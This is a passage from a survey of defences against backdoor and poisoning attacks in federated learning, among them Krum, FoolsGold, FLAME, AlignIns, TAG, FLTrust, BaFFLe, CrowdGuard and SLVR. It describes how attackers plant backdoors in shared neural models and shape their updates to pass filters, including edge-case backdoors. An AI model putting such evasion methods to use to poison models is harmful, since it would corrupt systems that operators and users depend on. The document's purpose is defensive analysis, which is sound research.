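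The tests in *FLAME* support the objection. With Krum, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 this was worse than using no defence, which gave 82%. A rule that discards many honest updates while keeping malicious ones raises the malicious share of the remaining updates.

### Giving less weight to clients that are too alike

*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) describes FoolsGold, a defence against sybils, which are many clients that one attacker controls. FoolsGold treats closeness to other updates as a sign of an attack, whereas Krum treats it as a sign of honesty. Sybils train towards the same goal, so their updates point in similar directions round after round. Updates from honest clients with heterogeneous data are rarely that similar.

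The server adds up each client's updates so far and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. This similarity is 1 if two totals point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server then finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, and the higher it is, the more the server lowers that client's weight. A client whose highest similarity is 0.95 loses almost all its influence. A correction called pardoning protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil, and the server rescales the weights so that at least one client keeps its full influence.

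FoolsGold therefore has no threshold and needs no estimate of the number of attackers. It does not need an honest majority either, since it reduces the weight of ninety sybils that act alike even if there are only ten honest clients. But a lone attacker may not resemble any other client and so may keep its full weight. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), the first version of the work, acknowledges that adjusting weights by similarity cannot handle every poisoning attack.

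The rule also depends on honest clients differing from one another. *FLAME* reports that FoolsGold eliminated the backdoor from a word-prediction model trained on Reddit posts, where each client held one user's writing, but left backdoor accuracy at 100% on CIFAR-10, where each client held a random set of images. Krum's guarantee instead requires honest clients to send similar updates, so an operator has to know something about the clients' data before choosing between the two.

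The comparisons also take computation and memory. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients and that the server must store a history for each client. Twenty clients make 190 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

### Comparing directions

*FLAME* uses angles to find outliers, and then assumes that some attackers will get past this filter. In each round, the server

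1. measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients;
2. looks for one dense cluster that contains more than half of them, and rejects everyone outside it;
3. clips the accepted updates to the median norm of the whole cohort;
4. averages them and adds random noise to the result.

The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, determines from the data how close two updates must be to belong together, so no distance threshold has to be set. Only the minimum cluster size is fixed, at m/2 + 1. Earlier defences sorted updates into two groups and always rejected the smaller one, so they rejected honest clients even in rounds without an attacker. *FLAME* can accept every update. The server sets the clipping limit to the median norm of all updates, including rejected ones. As long as attackers are in the minority, this median stays within the honest range even if the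 filter has rejected the wrong clients.

The noise has a standard deviation of λ × S, where S is the median norm, so it shrinks as honest updates do. The operator sets λ through two differential-privacy parameters, ε and δ:

λ = (1/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The *FLAME* paper argues that enough noise of this kind removes any backdoor. It also proves that filtering and clipping reduce the noise required, but only for linear models. For neural networks the evidence is experimental. In one test on network traffic from household devices, 40 of 100 clients were malicious. With noise alone, the server needed a standard deviation of 0.10 to eliminate the backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary traffic fell to 54%. After filtering and clipping, 0.01 was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%. Against an attack that keeps malicious models close to honest ones, the full defence cut the backdoor's success rate to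 0% on all three datasets, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of training without an attack.

Comparing angles resolves part of the objection to Krum. In the second example, E points the same way as honest client A, so by angle it is no closer to the others than A is, and being short no longer helps it. If E is accepted, the server averages it with a majority of the cohort instead of using it as the whole model. The paper is unclear about what the server compares. Its text describes angles between updates, but its algorithm compares complete local models, which all start from the same global model. If that model is (100, 0), the opposite updates (0, 3) and (0, −3) produce local models only about 3.4 degrees apart. The paper's claim that scaling an update leaves its angle unchanged therefore holds only if the server compares the updates themselves.

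Adding noise defends against attackers whose models resemble honest ones. In a test with 80 malicious clients out of 200, the attackers varied how much of their data they poisoned, which closed the gap between malicious and honest models. With filtering alone, the backdoor's success rate was 100%. With all the defense's steps in place, it fell to 0%, even though two-thirds of the accepted models were malicious. *FLAME* explains that an attacker who imitates honest models closely enough to pass the filter must also weaken the backdoor, which the noise can then mask.

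AlignIns makes the comparison of directions more detailed. Xu, Zhang and Hu, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), argue that one angle for millions of parameters can hide a small but important difference. They give each update two scores:

- The direction score is the cosine similarity between the update and the current global model.
- The sign score uses a majority vote. For each parameter, the server checks whether most clients want to raise or lower it. It then takes the 30% of parameters that the update changes most and computes the fraction on which the update agrees with the majority. If it agrees on 80 of 100 such parameters, its score is 0.8.

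The server subtracts the median from each of an update's two scores and divides by the standard deviation. It accepts the update only if both results lie between −1 and 1, then clips the accepted updates to their median norm. It therefore also rejects clients that agree with the majority unusually well, which makes simple imitation less useful. The operator sets the two cut-offs, both 1.0 by default, and can lower them for more security. This default is fairly strict. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, each test alone would reject about a third of honest updates. Attackers with extreme scores can widen the accepted range by increasing the standard deviation, but only to a degree, because both scores have a fixed minimum and maximum.

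With four malicious clients out of 20 and similar data on every client, AlignIns reduced the average attack success rate to 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Xu and colleagues also tested the parts of the defence separately on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. The attack success rate was 94% with the sign score alone, 78% with the direction score alone and 47% with both. Adding the clipping reduced it to 1.7%. Although AlignIns was designed around direction, much of its success therefore came from a norm limit, which the first view recommends for every update.

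### Adaptive settings, client histories and critical layers

Several defences from 2026 keep the basic idea and try to repair its weak points. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reliance on fixed settings. It builds on an earlier defence called Scope, which exaggerates the differences between updates before comparing them. The server normalises each update and raises the size of every parameter to a power φ, keeping its sign. With φ = 2, parameters of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is nine times the smaller instead of three.

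Scope uses the same power in every round. If the power is too high, honest clients with unusual data look malicious, and if it is too low, a well-hidden backdoor stays hidden. FAROS sets it from D, which measures how unevenly the updates are spread around their average direction:

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) × exp(−k × D)

The server sets the power φ near φ_max when the updates lie close together, which may indicate a stealthy attack, and lowers it towards 1 when they are scattered. It then finds a core set of clients with the smallest total distance to all the others, averages their updates and accepts the clients nearest to that average. Scope started from a single client, so a bad starting choice could make it accept the wrong clients.

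FAROS adapts only the power. The operator chooses φ_max, the decay rate k, the size of the core set and the number of clients to accept. Because that last number is fixed, FAROS rejects a fixed number of clients per round, as Multi-Krum does. Attackers' updates count towards D, so attackers have some influence over the power.

Hu and colleagues tested FAROS with 200 clients, 20 per round, against three attacks on each of two datasets. Their main table gives attack success rates between 0.5% and 3.8%, but their text gives higher figures for two of the six tests, 4.67% instead of 2.67% and 5.78% instead of 3.78%. The discrepancy matters because the improvement is small. In the first of these tests, the attack success rate against Scope was 5.12%, so the rate against FAROS was either about half that or only slightly lower.

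*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) also compares each client's new update with its past ones, to catch attackers who poison only some rounds to avoid attention. The server keeps a running average of each client's updates, weighted toward recent rounds, and measures how well the new update matches it. Most honest clients should match their own history well. The server flags the smaller group of clients whose match is poor.

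A separate check compares the clients in a round with each other. The server reduces each client's changes to the model's final layer to two dimensions, then divides the clients into two clusters. It treats the cluster with more similar members as suspect, on the same reasoning as FoolsGold. When data differs between clients, the server estimates the number of clusters instead of always using two.

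Some malicious updates may still pass, so STAR-FL also counts the signs of the accepted updates. For each parameter, the server subtracts the number of clients whose updates lower it from the number whose updates raise it. If the difference exceeds a threshold of 3 or 4 in either direction, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise it applies the change in reverse. With ten accepted clients and a threshold of 3, the server applies the average change if the split is seven to three (a difference of 4) and reverses it if the split is six to four (a difference of 2).

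With 30% malicious clients, STAR-FL lowered the attack success rate from plain averaging's 100% to 3.6% on Fashion-MNIST, from 77.5% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 52% to 7% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points on Fashion-MNIST and by more than five on the other two. It is hard to tell how much the client histories contribute, because with 10% malicious clients the full method did better than sign counting alone on CIFAR-10 (3.2% against 4.7% attack success) but worse on Fashion-MNIST (2.3% against 1.3%). Tabassum and Wu also describe the filter in two incompatible ways. In their text, it removes an update only if both checks flag it, but in their algorithm it removes an update if either check does, which would reject many more honest clients.

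*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a backdoor tends to change a few layers of a neural network much more than the rest. Comparing whole updates hides this signal among millions of ordinary parameters. In every round, the paper's defence, also called FedSurrogate, finds the five layers on which the clients' directions differ most and looks for a majority cluster using only those layers.

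The server then reviews the result using a score that it keeps for each client over many rounds. The score is based on how the client's parameters line up with the average update in certain middle and late layers. The server can use it to remove clients from the trusted cluster or move suspects back in. Anyone who wanted to use the method would have to resolve a contradiction in its description. According to the text, honest clients score high, but the stated rule restores suspects with low scores and demotes trusted clients with very high ones.

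When FedSurrogate rejects a client's update, the server replaces the parameters in the critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client and leaves the other layers unchanged. The resulting model enters the average with a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for a rescued client and 1 for a trusted one. If the server catches all four attackers among 20 clients and flags nobody else, the attackers' remaining layers make up 1.2/17.2, or 7%, of the average. This is safe only if the backdoor is confined to the layers that the server replaced.

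Abacha and colleagues report tests on four image datasets with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Attack success rates were below 2.1%, and clean accuracy was at most about three points lower than with plain averaging. False rejection rates were below 10%, compared with 31% to 32% for *FLAME*. Every client took part in every round, so the server could build up a long history for each one.

### An honest majority in every round

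Except for FoolsGold, all these rules need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones in the cohort. An honest majority in the whole population does not guarantee one in every cohort. If an attacker controls 20 of 100 clients and the server draws ten at random, at least half of the cohort is malicious in about 2.5% of rounds. With 30 malicious clients, the figure is about 14%. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, had every client take part in every round for this reason. Large cohorts greatly reduce the risk, and if 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 100 clients per round, a malicious majority practically never occurs.

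Most of these rules need a majority of honest clients, but a majority is not always enough. The robustness proof for AlignIns requires fewer than a third of the updates to be malicious. FedSurrogate assumes only an honest majority, but in its tests on CIFAR-10 the attack success rate rose from below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients to 15% with 40% and 75% with 45%.

| Rule | Effect of resembling other clients | What the operator sets | Malicious updates it is meant to withstand |
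|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Acceptance | f | At most (m − 3)/2 |
| Multi-Krum | Acceptance | f and the number to keep | At most (m − 3)/2 |
| FoolsGold | Less weight | No number of attackers | Any number, if they act alike |
| FLAME | Acceptance | ε and δ | Under half |
| AlignIns | Acceptance, unless agreement is unusually high | Two cut-offs and the share of parameters to check | Under a third in its proof |
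| FAROS | Acceptance | φ_max, k, core size and the number to keep | Under half |
| STAR-FL | Suspicion | Weight of past rounds and the sign threshold | Under half |
| FedSurrogate | Acceptance | Number of critical layers, a rescue limit and the reduced weights | Under half |

Only Krum and Multi-Krum take the number of attackers as an explicit setting. FAROS requires a similar guess, because the operator decides how many clients to accept.

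Every rule in the table also requires the server to read individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. *FLAME* addresses this by using two servers. Each client splits its model into two parts that add up to the original and sends one to each server. Neither part alone reveals the model. The servers use cryptography to run the defence jointly, with a simpler clustering algorithm to reduce overhead. Clients must trust the two operators not to combine their parts.

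FoolsGold, STAR-FL and FedSurrogate also need the server to recognise the same client from one round to the next. A group of twenty hospitals can easily accept this. With phones, the server would have little history to use. If it draws 1,000 clients per round from ten million, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds.

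## Third view: judge each update against a trusted reference

When most of a cohort is malicious, comparing the clients with each other favours the attackers, because their updates define what is normal. A server with its own clean data, known as root data, can avoid this. In each round it trains a copy of the global model on that data, as a client would, and compares the clients' models with the result.

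Attackers cannot alter this reference however many clients they control, so a malicious majority doesn't defeat the defence by itself. The server trains a new reference every round, so it moves with the global model. It changes a lot early in training, when honest clients' models do too, and less later. The operator doesn't have to predict how large honest updates will be or how many attackers there are. If every client's update resembles the reference, the server can accept them all.

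### How TAG scores a client

*Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* (Lavond, Cheng and Li, 2024) compares the models' outputs instead of their parameters. A classifier gives each image one number per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. A backdoored model usually still picks the right class for a clean image, but its logits shift, especially for the class the attacker wants. The server can therefore look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

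TAG relies on a trusted user who trains the global model on their own clean data in every round. The server runs the old global model, the trusted user's model and every client's model on the trusted user's images. For each class, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to measure how far local training has shifted the logits.

This distance compares two sets of numbers. Each set has some fraction of its numbers below a given cut-off, and the distance is the largest difference between the two fractions over all cut-offs. If 40% of the "bird" logits were below 2 before local training and 25% are below 2 afterwards, the distance is at least 0.15. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions whose ranges do not overlap.

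Write v(c) for a model's distance on class c. A client's score is its largest distance over all classes, and the threshold is

T = β × (the trusted user's largest distance)

where β is a coefficient of at least 1. The server excludes clients whose score exceeds T and averages the rest. The trusted user's own model does not enter the average.

In an invented example, the trusted user's largest distance is 0.12, so the threshold is 0.24 with a coefficient of 2 and 0.132 with a coefficient of 1.1.

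| Model | Cat | Dog | Bird | Score | β = 2 | β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted user | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | – | – |
| A, honest | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 | Accepted | Rejected |
| B, honest, mostly dog photos | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 | Rejected | Rejected |
| C, malicious, target "bird" | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Rejected | Rejected |
| D, malicious, weaker backdoor | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Accepted | Rejected |

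With a coefficient of 2, the server rejects the honest client B and accepts the malicious client D. Lowering the coefficient to 1.1 excludes D but also A, so no client is left. No coefficient separates the honest clients from the malicious ones here, because D scores lower than B.

Using the largest distance instead of the average matters when there are many classes. In a model with 100 classes, a large shift in one of them would barely change the average.

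### Where the coefficient of 2 comes from

Ideally, the threshold would equal the largest score that any honest client could produce in that round. The trusted user is the only client known to be honest, and its score is probably lower than that maximum, so the coefficient raises the threshold to make up the difference.

Lavond and colleagues work out how large it should be under a simple assumption. Suppose that for each class c, the distance v(c) of an honest client is equally likely to take any value between 0 and some limit b(c), which is the same for all honest clients. Let v be a client's largest distance and b the largest of the limits. Then

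E[v] ≤ b ≤ 2 × E[v]

where E[v] is the average value of v. The left side holds because no distance exceeds b. For the right side, take the class whose limit is b. Its distance averages b/2, and v is at least as large as the distance for any single class, so E[v] is at least b/2. Twice the trusted user's average score is therefore enough to cover every honest client.

The coefficient needs to be 2 only in the worst case, when one class accounts for nearly all of the change. If there are k classes with the same limit and independent distances, E[v] is b × k/(k + 1), and the coefficient needs to be only 1.1 for ten classes and 1.01 for a hundred. Lavond and colleagues concede that it may be unreasonable to assume uniform distances, since many training settings affect the distances.

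The bound also concerns the trusted user's average score, while the server observes a single score per round. Under the same assumptions, an honest client's score exceeds β times the trusted user's score with probability

½ × β⁻ᵏ

With ten classes, a coefficient of 1.1 would reject about 19% of honest clients each round, and a coefficient of 2 would reject about 0.05%. With a single class, even a coefficient of 2 would reject 25% of them.

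Chance can also make the threshold too high. Lavond and colleagues call the single-round threshold precarious because a lucky malicious client can get past it in some rounds. They therefore smooth it across rounds with a procedure called Global-Min Mean Smoothing, which they consider a necessary part of the method. Averaging over rounds generally brings the trusted user's score closer to its expected value, which is the quantity in the bound, but the threshold also responds more slowly when honest models start to change less.

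### Four attackers among ten clients

Lavond and colleagues tested TAG on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each used 100 clients with 500 images each, and the STL-10 test used 20 clients with 400 each. Ten clients took part in each round, and one, two or four of them were malicious. The same attackers took part in every round, starting with the first. Each malicious client stamped a pixel pattern on 10% of its images and changed their labels to the target class.

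They used two published attacks. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part. Neurotoxin confines the malicious update to parameters that honest clients rarely change much, so that the backdoor lasts longer.

TAG neutralised the backdoor on all three datasets, even with four attackers among ten clients, with little loss of clean accuracy. The main tests gave the same result on a second type of neural network. Three other defences failed at every share of malicious clients, with and without Neurotoxin. One replaces the average of the updates with the median of each parameter, and another uses a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. The third, FLTrust, uses clean data, as TAG does. It delayed the backdoor in some tests but did not prevent it.

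Lavond and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method compares. An attacker trains mostly on the ordinary task and gives the backdoor little weight, so a malicious update can look much like an honest one, while the resulting models still behave differently. They also acknowledge that quite different parameters can produce similar outputs, so a defence that compares updates might catch a model that TAG lets through. None of their tests produced such a case, but they suggest combining the two kinds of defence.

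These results are impressive given how persistent the attacks are. The main tests gave every client nearly the same mix of classes, but Lavond and colleagues also report success with heterogeneous data.

The coefficient was 2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 1.1 for STL-10. The number of classes cannot explain the difference, because CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have ten. One possible explanation is the attackers' learning rate. On STL-10, except in the Neurotoxin attacks, malicious clients used a rate of 0.005, half that of the honest clients. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both groups used 0.01. The lower rate may have kept the malicious models closer to the global model, so that only a tighter threshold would catch them.

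If so, the right coefficient depends on the attacker's choices, which the operator does not know. The experimenters could measure the attack success rate because they had chosen the trigger. The operator of a real server could simulate attacks with its own triggers, but a coefficient tuned on them might not work against someone else's attack. Lavond and colleagues considered letting the data determine the coefficient, but didn't pursue it because a coefficient of 2 often worked well. A fixed coefficient still adapts better than a fixed norm limit because it multiplies a quantity that the server remeasures every round.

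### FLTrust: direction and length

*FLTrust* (2020) compares the updates themselves. The server trains on its root data and obtains a root update u₀. Each client's update uᵢ then gets a trust score, the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values set to zero:

sᵢ = max(0, (uᵢ · u₀) / (‖uᵢ‖ × ‖u₀‖))

The server rescales every update to the length of u₀ and averages them, using the scores as weights. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes the score as a clipped cosine similarity, so an update that points away from u₀ gets no weight.

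Suppose the root update is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest client sends (4, 3) and an attacker sends (40, −20). The honest update scores 0.96 and already has length 5. The attacker's update scores 0.18 and is scaled down to length 5, which makes it about (4.5, −2.2). The average weighted by these scores is (4.1, 2.2), whereas a plain average of the original updates would have been (22, −8.5), dominated by the attacker's update.

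This gives a guarantee that holds even if every client is malicious. The result is a weighted average of vectors of length ‖u₀‖, so it cannot be longer than ‖u₀‖. Every vector with any weight points at least partly in the direction of u₀, so the average does too. With a global learning rate of 1, the model therefore never moves farther in a round than the root update would have moved it, and it never moves away from the root direction.

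However, the guarantee still allows a wide range of malicious updates. In a space of a million dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and about half of all directions have a slightly positive cosine with u₀. An attacker who also trains on the ordinary task can easily get a positive score. Since the scores act only as relative weights, a malicious update that scores 0.1 counts as much as an honest one with the same score, and honest updates may well score that low when clients' data differs from the root data.

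Tusar and Sazid tested FLTrust on network traffic records, with two malicious clients among ten and six random seeds per test. The server had at least 1,024 clean records that did not come from the clients' data. The trigger added a fixed amount to certain features of a record, and the attacker wanted the model to label such records as harmless. With a small trigger, the attack success rate was 40% without a defence and 23% with FLTrust. Their own method, RepGuard, reduced it to 10%. With a trigger four times as large, the backdoor succeeded almost every time, with or without a defence. A conspicuous trigger is probably easier to learn, so the malicious update needs to differ less from an honest one.

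The outcome also varied between datasets. On two of the three, neither method reduced the success of a strong trigger, but on the third, FLTrust lowered it from 99.9% to 58.6%. Tusar and Sazid conclude that a trusted reference makes backdoors harder to plant but doesn't prevent them. When they let the server test each model with the attacker's own trigger, the attack success rate under RepGuard fell from 49% to 12%, so testing on clean data alone evidently misses much of what a test with the trigger would detect.

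The two methods differ on whether to include the root update in the average. *FLTrust* leaves it out because the root dataset is small and may differ from the clients' data, yet the root update would get the maximum score of 1 and reduce the influence of honest updates. RepGuard includes it. When Tusar and Sazid removed it, the attack success rate rose from 49% to 71%, while their measure of classification quality improved slightly, from 0.655 to 0.682. The results varied widely between seeds, but the rise in attack success makes sense because the root update is the only contribution certain to be free of the backdoor.

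### Where the clean data comes from

Federated learning exists because data is hard to collect in one place, so it is odd to require the server to have some. Ebron, Zhang and Yang call such root datasets impractical. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) also reject the assumption that a server has validation data. They add that clients who gave it their data would lose the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide.

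This objection is strong for private messages or medical records, but weaker where the operator has trained a model before federated learning begins. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a provider that first trains a model on its own clean data, then lets clients fine-tune it. The provider keeps 100 images per class, 1,000 in all, as root data for FLTrust. A phone company could pay people to label photographs, or a group of hospitals could ask one trusted member to act as TAG's trusted user.

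A small amount of trusted data can be enough. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) presents a defence that works with about 50 held-out samples. If the server has none, it can use data of a different kind. The defence alters the samples slightly to mislead the combined model, then measures how the clients' models respond to the altered samples. Lavond and colleagues say that TAG's performance is stable whatever the size or class mix of the trusted data.

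*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* adapts FLTrust to a network without a server, and assumes that the root data is public so that every client can compute the root update. An attacker can then compute it too, and check in advance what score a malicious update will get.

Whether the data represents unusual clients is harder to settle. Fifty clean photographs may be enough to show what normal training looks like for most clients, but of little use for judging a client with photographs of rare animals or unusual handwriting. TAG's bound assumes that the limits b(c) are the same for every honest client, and client B in the example shows what can happen when they are not. If the root data contains none of a client's usual inputs, the server may treat a legitimate model change as suspicious. This can happen even when the reference cannot be corrupted, and it affects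 the same clients in every round.

The reference can also become out of date. In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) started training with 100 clients who held MNIST digits, then switched some of them to photographs of house numbers. Two rules used a fixed set of MNIST images to limit the updates' length or position, and both rejected every update from the clients with new data. An adaptive norm limit based on the median also failed, because the new updates were much longer than the median. A server could collect new root data as its clients change, but it would first have to notice the change, which is difficult when it cannot see their data.

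### Letting clients vote on the new global model

Together, the clients have more varied data than any server could collect, and *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses that data to check the global model. In each round, the server asks a random group of clients to test the new model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. The clients see only complete global models, so the method works with ordinary secure aggregation.

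Each validating client looks at two error rates per class: the share of its images that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that are wrongly given the class's label. An honest round should change these rates only slightly, while a new backdoor is likely to change them noticeably for one or a few classes.

To judge what counts as a slight change, the client also receives recent global models that passed the test, usually 21. It calculates how the error rates changed from each model to the next, which gives 20 numbers per step for ten classes. It then computes the local outlier factor, a standard measure of how isolated the latest step is relative to its neighbours. The client votes to reject if this factor is higher than the average for the last few accepted models.

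The server discards the new global model if at least q of the n validating clients vote against it. Suppose z of the validators lie. Then q must be greater than z so that the liars alone can't reject a good model, and at most n − z so that the honest validators alone can reject a bad one. With ten validators and three liars, q must be between 4 and 7.

Honest validators also make mistakes, because few of them have data on every class. Andreina and colleagues estimate that if half of the honest validators miss an attack, a group of ten can still tolerate three liars. This holds only if no honest validators reject good models, since their votes would add to those of the liars. If 40% of honest validators miss an attack and 40% reject a good model, a suitable q exists only if the group has at most one liar.

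In the tests, one client attacked by model replacement. On CIFAR-10 images, ten validating clients with a quorum of 5 detected every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds. The server alone, using the same test on its own data, also detected every attack but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. On handwritten characters from 3,550 clients, the validators made no mistakes with a history of 21 models but missed every attack with a history of 11.

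Andreina and colleagues credit the variety of the clients' data, but voting itself could account for much of the improvement. If ten validators each independently raised a false alarm in 15% of rounds, five or more would do so in the same round only about 1% of the time. A second test supports their explanation better. In it, the attacker knew the defence and adjusted the malicious update until it passed on the attacker's own data. The server alone missed a third of the attacks in two of three settings, while the server and clients together missed none. Each run contained only a few attacks, so these rates are rough.

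BaFFLe judges a whole round at once. The server cannot tell which client caused a rejection, so it discards the honest updates along with the malicious one. With 5 malicious clients among 100 and ten drawn per round, an attacker who does nothing to hide could make the server throw away about 42% of its rounds. Small changes from a slow attacker may pass the test and then become part of the history that clients use to judge later models. The experiments used model replacement, which changes the global model abruptly, so they do not show how well BaFFLe works against slow attacks.

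The server also has to send every validator the earlier models. With 20 models of 10 megabytes each, that is about 200 megabytes per validator per round, which compression could reduce to about 20 megabytes.

### Inspecting individual models on the clients' data

CrowdGuard lets clients judge each update separately, so the server can remove a malicious one and keep the rest. Sending everyone's model to everyone else would normally expose private data. Rieger and colleagues avoid this with secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Other machines can also verify which program an enclave is running. The server's part runs in an enclave too, so the operator does not see the individual models either.

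Inside the enclave, the program runs the client's data through each model and records the output of every layer. A backdoor may leave the model's final answer on a clean image unchanged, but Rieger and colleagues argue that it must change the output of some earlier layer or become weaker. The program measures how much each model's layer outputs differ from the global model's, in both direction and distance. It divides each measurement by the same measurement for the validating client's own model, subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping its original sign.

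For example, suppose the client's own model has moved by 0.20, another honest model by 0.22 and a malicious one by 0.30. The ratios to the client's own movement are 1.1 and 1.5. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.1 and 0.5, a fivefold difference, and squaring these values makes the difference 25-fold.

The program then reduces each model's values to a single number and tests whether these numbers are spread evenly around their median. If the tests find a significant difference, it divides the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats this until nothing looks suspicious or it has removed almost half the models. Repeating this can expose a second group of attackers with a different backdoor.

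Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard caught every malicious model and rejected no honest ones in a wide range of tests on image datasets, including some with heterogeneous data. Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average. They designed the system mainly for organisations such as hospitals, which should have suitable hardware. They also assume the enclaves are secure, although researchers have extracted data and keys from real ones.

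An enclave proves that a client ran the right program, but a malicious client can still cast a dishonest vote by feeding the program manipulated data. The server therefore groups the clients into two clusters by how similar their votes are and drops the smaller cluster. It then takes a majority vote among the remaining clients.

Suppose 49 of 100 validators are malicious and vote that every model is clean. If one honest validator wrongly approves a malicious model, a simple vote ends 50 to 50 and the model may pass. If the server first removes the 49 identical ballots as the smaller cluster, the remaining validators reject the model by 50 to 1. With 51 malicious validators, the same step would remove the honest ones.

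The main advantage of a trusted reference is that a server with its own clean data can, at least in principle, withstand a malicious majority. Client validation loses this advantage, because BaFFLe and CrowdGuard both need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones. But their reference covers unusual data and changes as the clients do.

### Validation when nobody may see the updates

SLVR makes the same exchange without special hardware by using secure multiparty computation, the kind of cryptography used by the two servers in *FLAME*. Each client splits its update and a sample of its data among a group of computing nodes. As long as most of the nodes are honest, they can run one client's model on another client's data without learning anything about either.

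The score is the gain in accuracy over the old global model. If a client's model classifies 83% of a validator's images correctly and the old model classified 80%, the client's model scores 0.03 on that validator's data. With 10 malicious clients among 100, the nodes pick a committee of 21 clients to supply data for judging each model. They drop the five highest and five lowest scores and average the other 11. They keep the 90 models with the best averages, provided their norms are below a multiple of the median. The operator has to estimate the number of malicious clients, because that number determines the size of the committee and how many models to reject.

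If only ten clients are malicious, a committee of 21 always has an honest majority, but dropping five scores at each end fully protects against at most five malicious members. If the nodes choose committees at random, about 0.5% of committees have more than five. With 20 malicious clients, the nodes use committees of 41 and drop ten scores at each end, and about 12% of committees have more than ten malicious members. Each false score of +1 that survives adds almost five percentage points to the average, which is more than an honest client is likely to gain in a round near convergence.

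Choi and colleagues tested this danger under conditions that favoured the attackers. They let malicious validators give every malicious model the highest possible score and every honest model the lowest, without finding data that would produce such scores. When 10% of clients were malicious and the attacker knew the defence, SLVR kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 73%. Accuracy fell to between 12% and 29% under the norm limits and similarity rules they compared it with. With 20% of clients malicious, SLVR still reached 72% after 1,000 rounds. In the test with house numbers, SLVR adapted to the new data because the clients' validation samples changed too, though Choi and colleagues had switched off its norm limit.

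All these attacks were designed to make the model less accurate, not to plant a backdoor. A backdoor need not reduce clean accuracy, so SLVR's score might rank a backdoored model among the best, though the norm limit would still restrict it. Choi and colleagues designed the framework to accept other scores, and TAG's distances would be a natural candidate. Calculating them requires sorting the models' outputs. SLVR already has a protocol for sorting hidden numbers, but it would have to run it for every class, model and validator.

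## Fourth view: no acceptance threshold is enough by itself

Holders of the fourth view argue that a server should not treat an update as safe just because it passes a threshold, whether the threshold is based on a norm limit, a comparison between clients or a trusted reference. They say that a backdoor may need only a small, ordinary-looking change, that an attacker who knows the threshold can craft updates that just pass it, and that the few malicious updates a filter misses add up over a long training run. Most of them would still use a threshold, but with a second defence to deal with the malicious updates it misses.

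### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors on rare inputs, which they call edge-case backdoors. In one example, images of Southwest Airlines planes, which Lycklama and colleagues also used later, are labelled as trucks. In another, favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos are labelled as negative.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, 200 clients held uneven mixes of classes, the server drew ten per round, and one attacker took part in every tenth round. An attacker who controlled their own training and kept their updates short got the backdoor past all five defences: clipping, added noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). Krum strengthened the attack because it sometimes selected the malicious update.

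Attackers who could only poison their data did worse. Their updates had large norms, and Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them on CIFAR-10, though clipping and the geometric median did not. The backdoor also weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the same planes, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of the examples. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their attack defeats every defence, and they measured its success on the planes with only 49 photographs, each in four orientations.

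These tests are good evidence that a malicious update can have an ordinary norm and lie close to honest ones. They are weaker evidence that one such update is enough for an attack to succeed, since one was not enough against the adaptive norm limit that Lycklama and colleagues tested. The tests also don't cover criteria that compare the models' outputs, as TAG does.

### What the theorems assume

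*Attack of the Tails* also gives a theoretical argument based on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Its main theorem is that if a network has adversarial examples, changing the weights of one layer can turn them into a backdoor. The changed network gives each unaltered backdoor input the output that the original network gave the altered version, and its outputs on a given list of ordinary examples stay the same.

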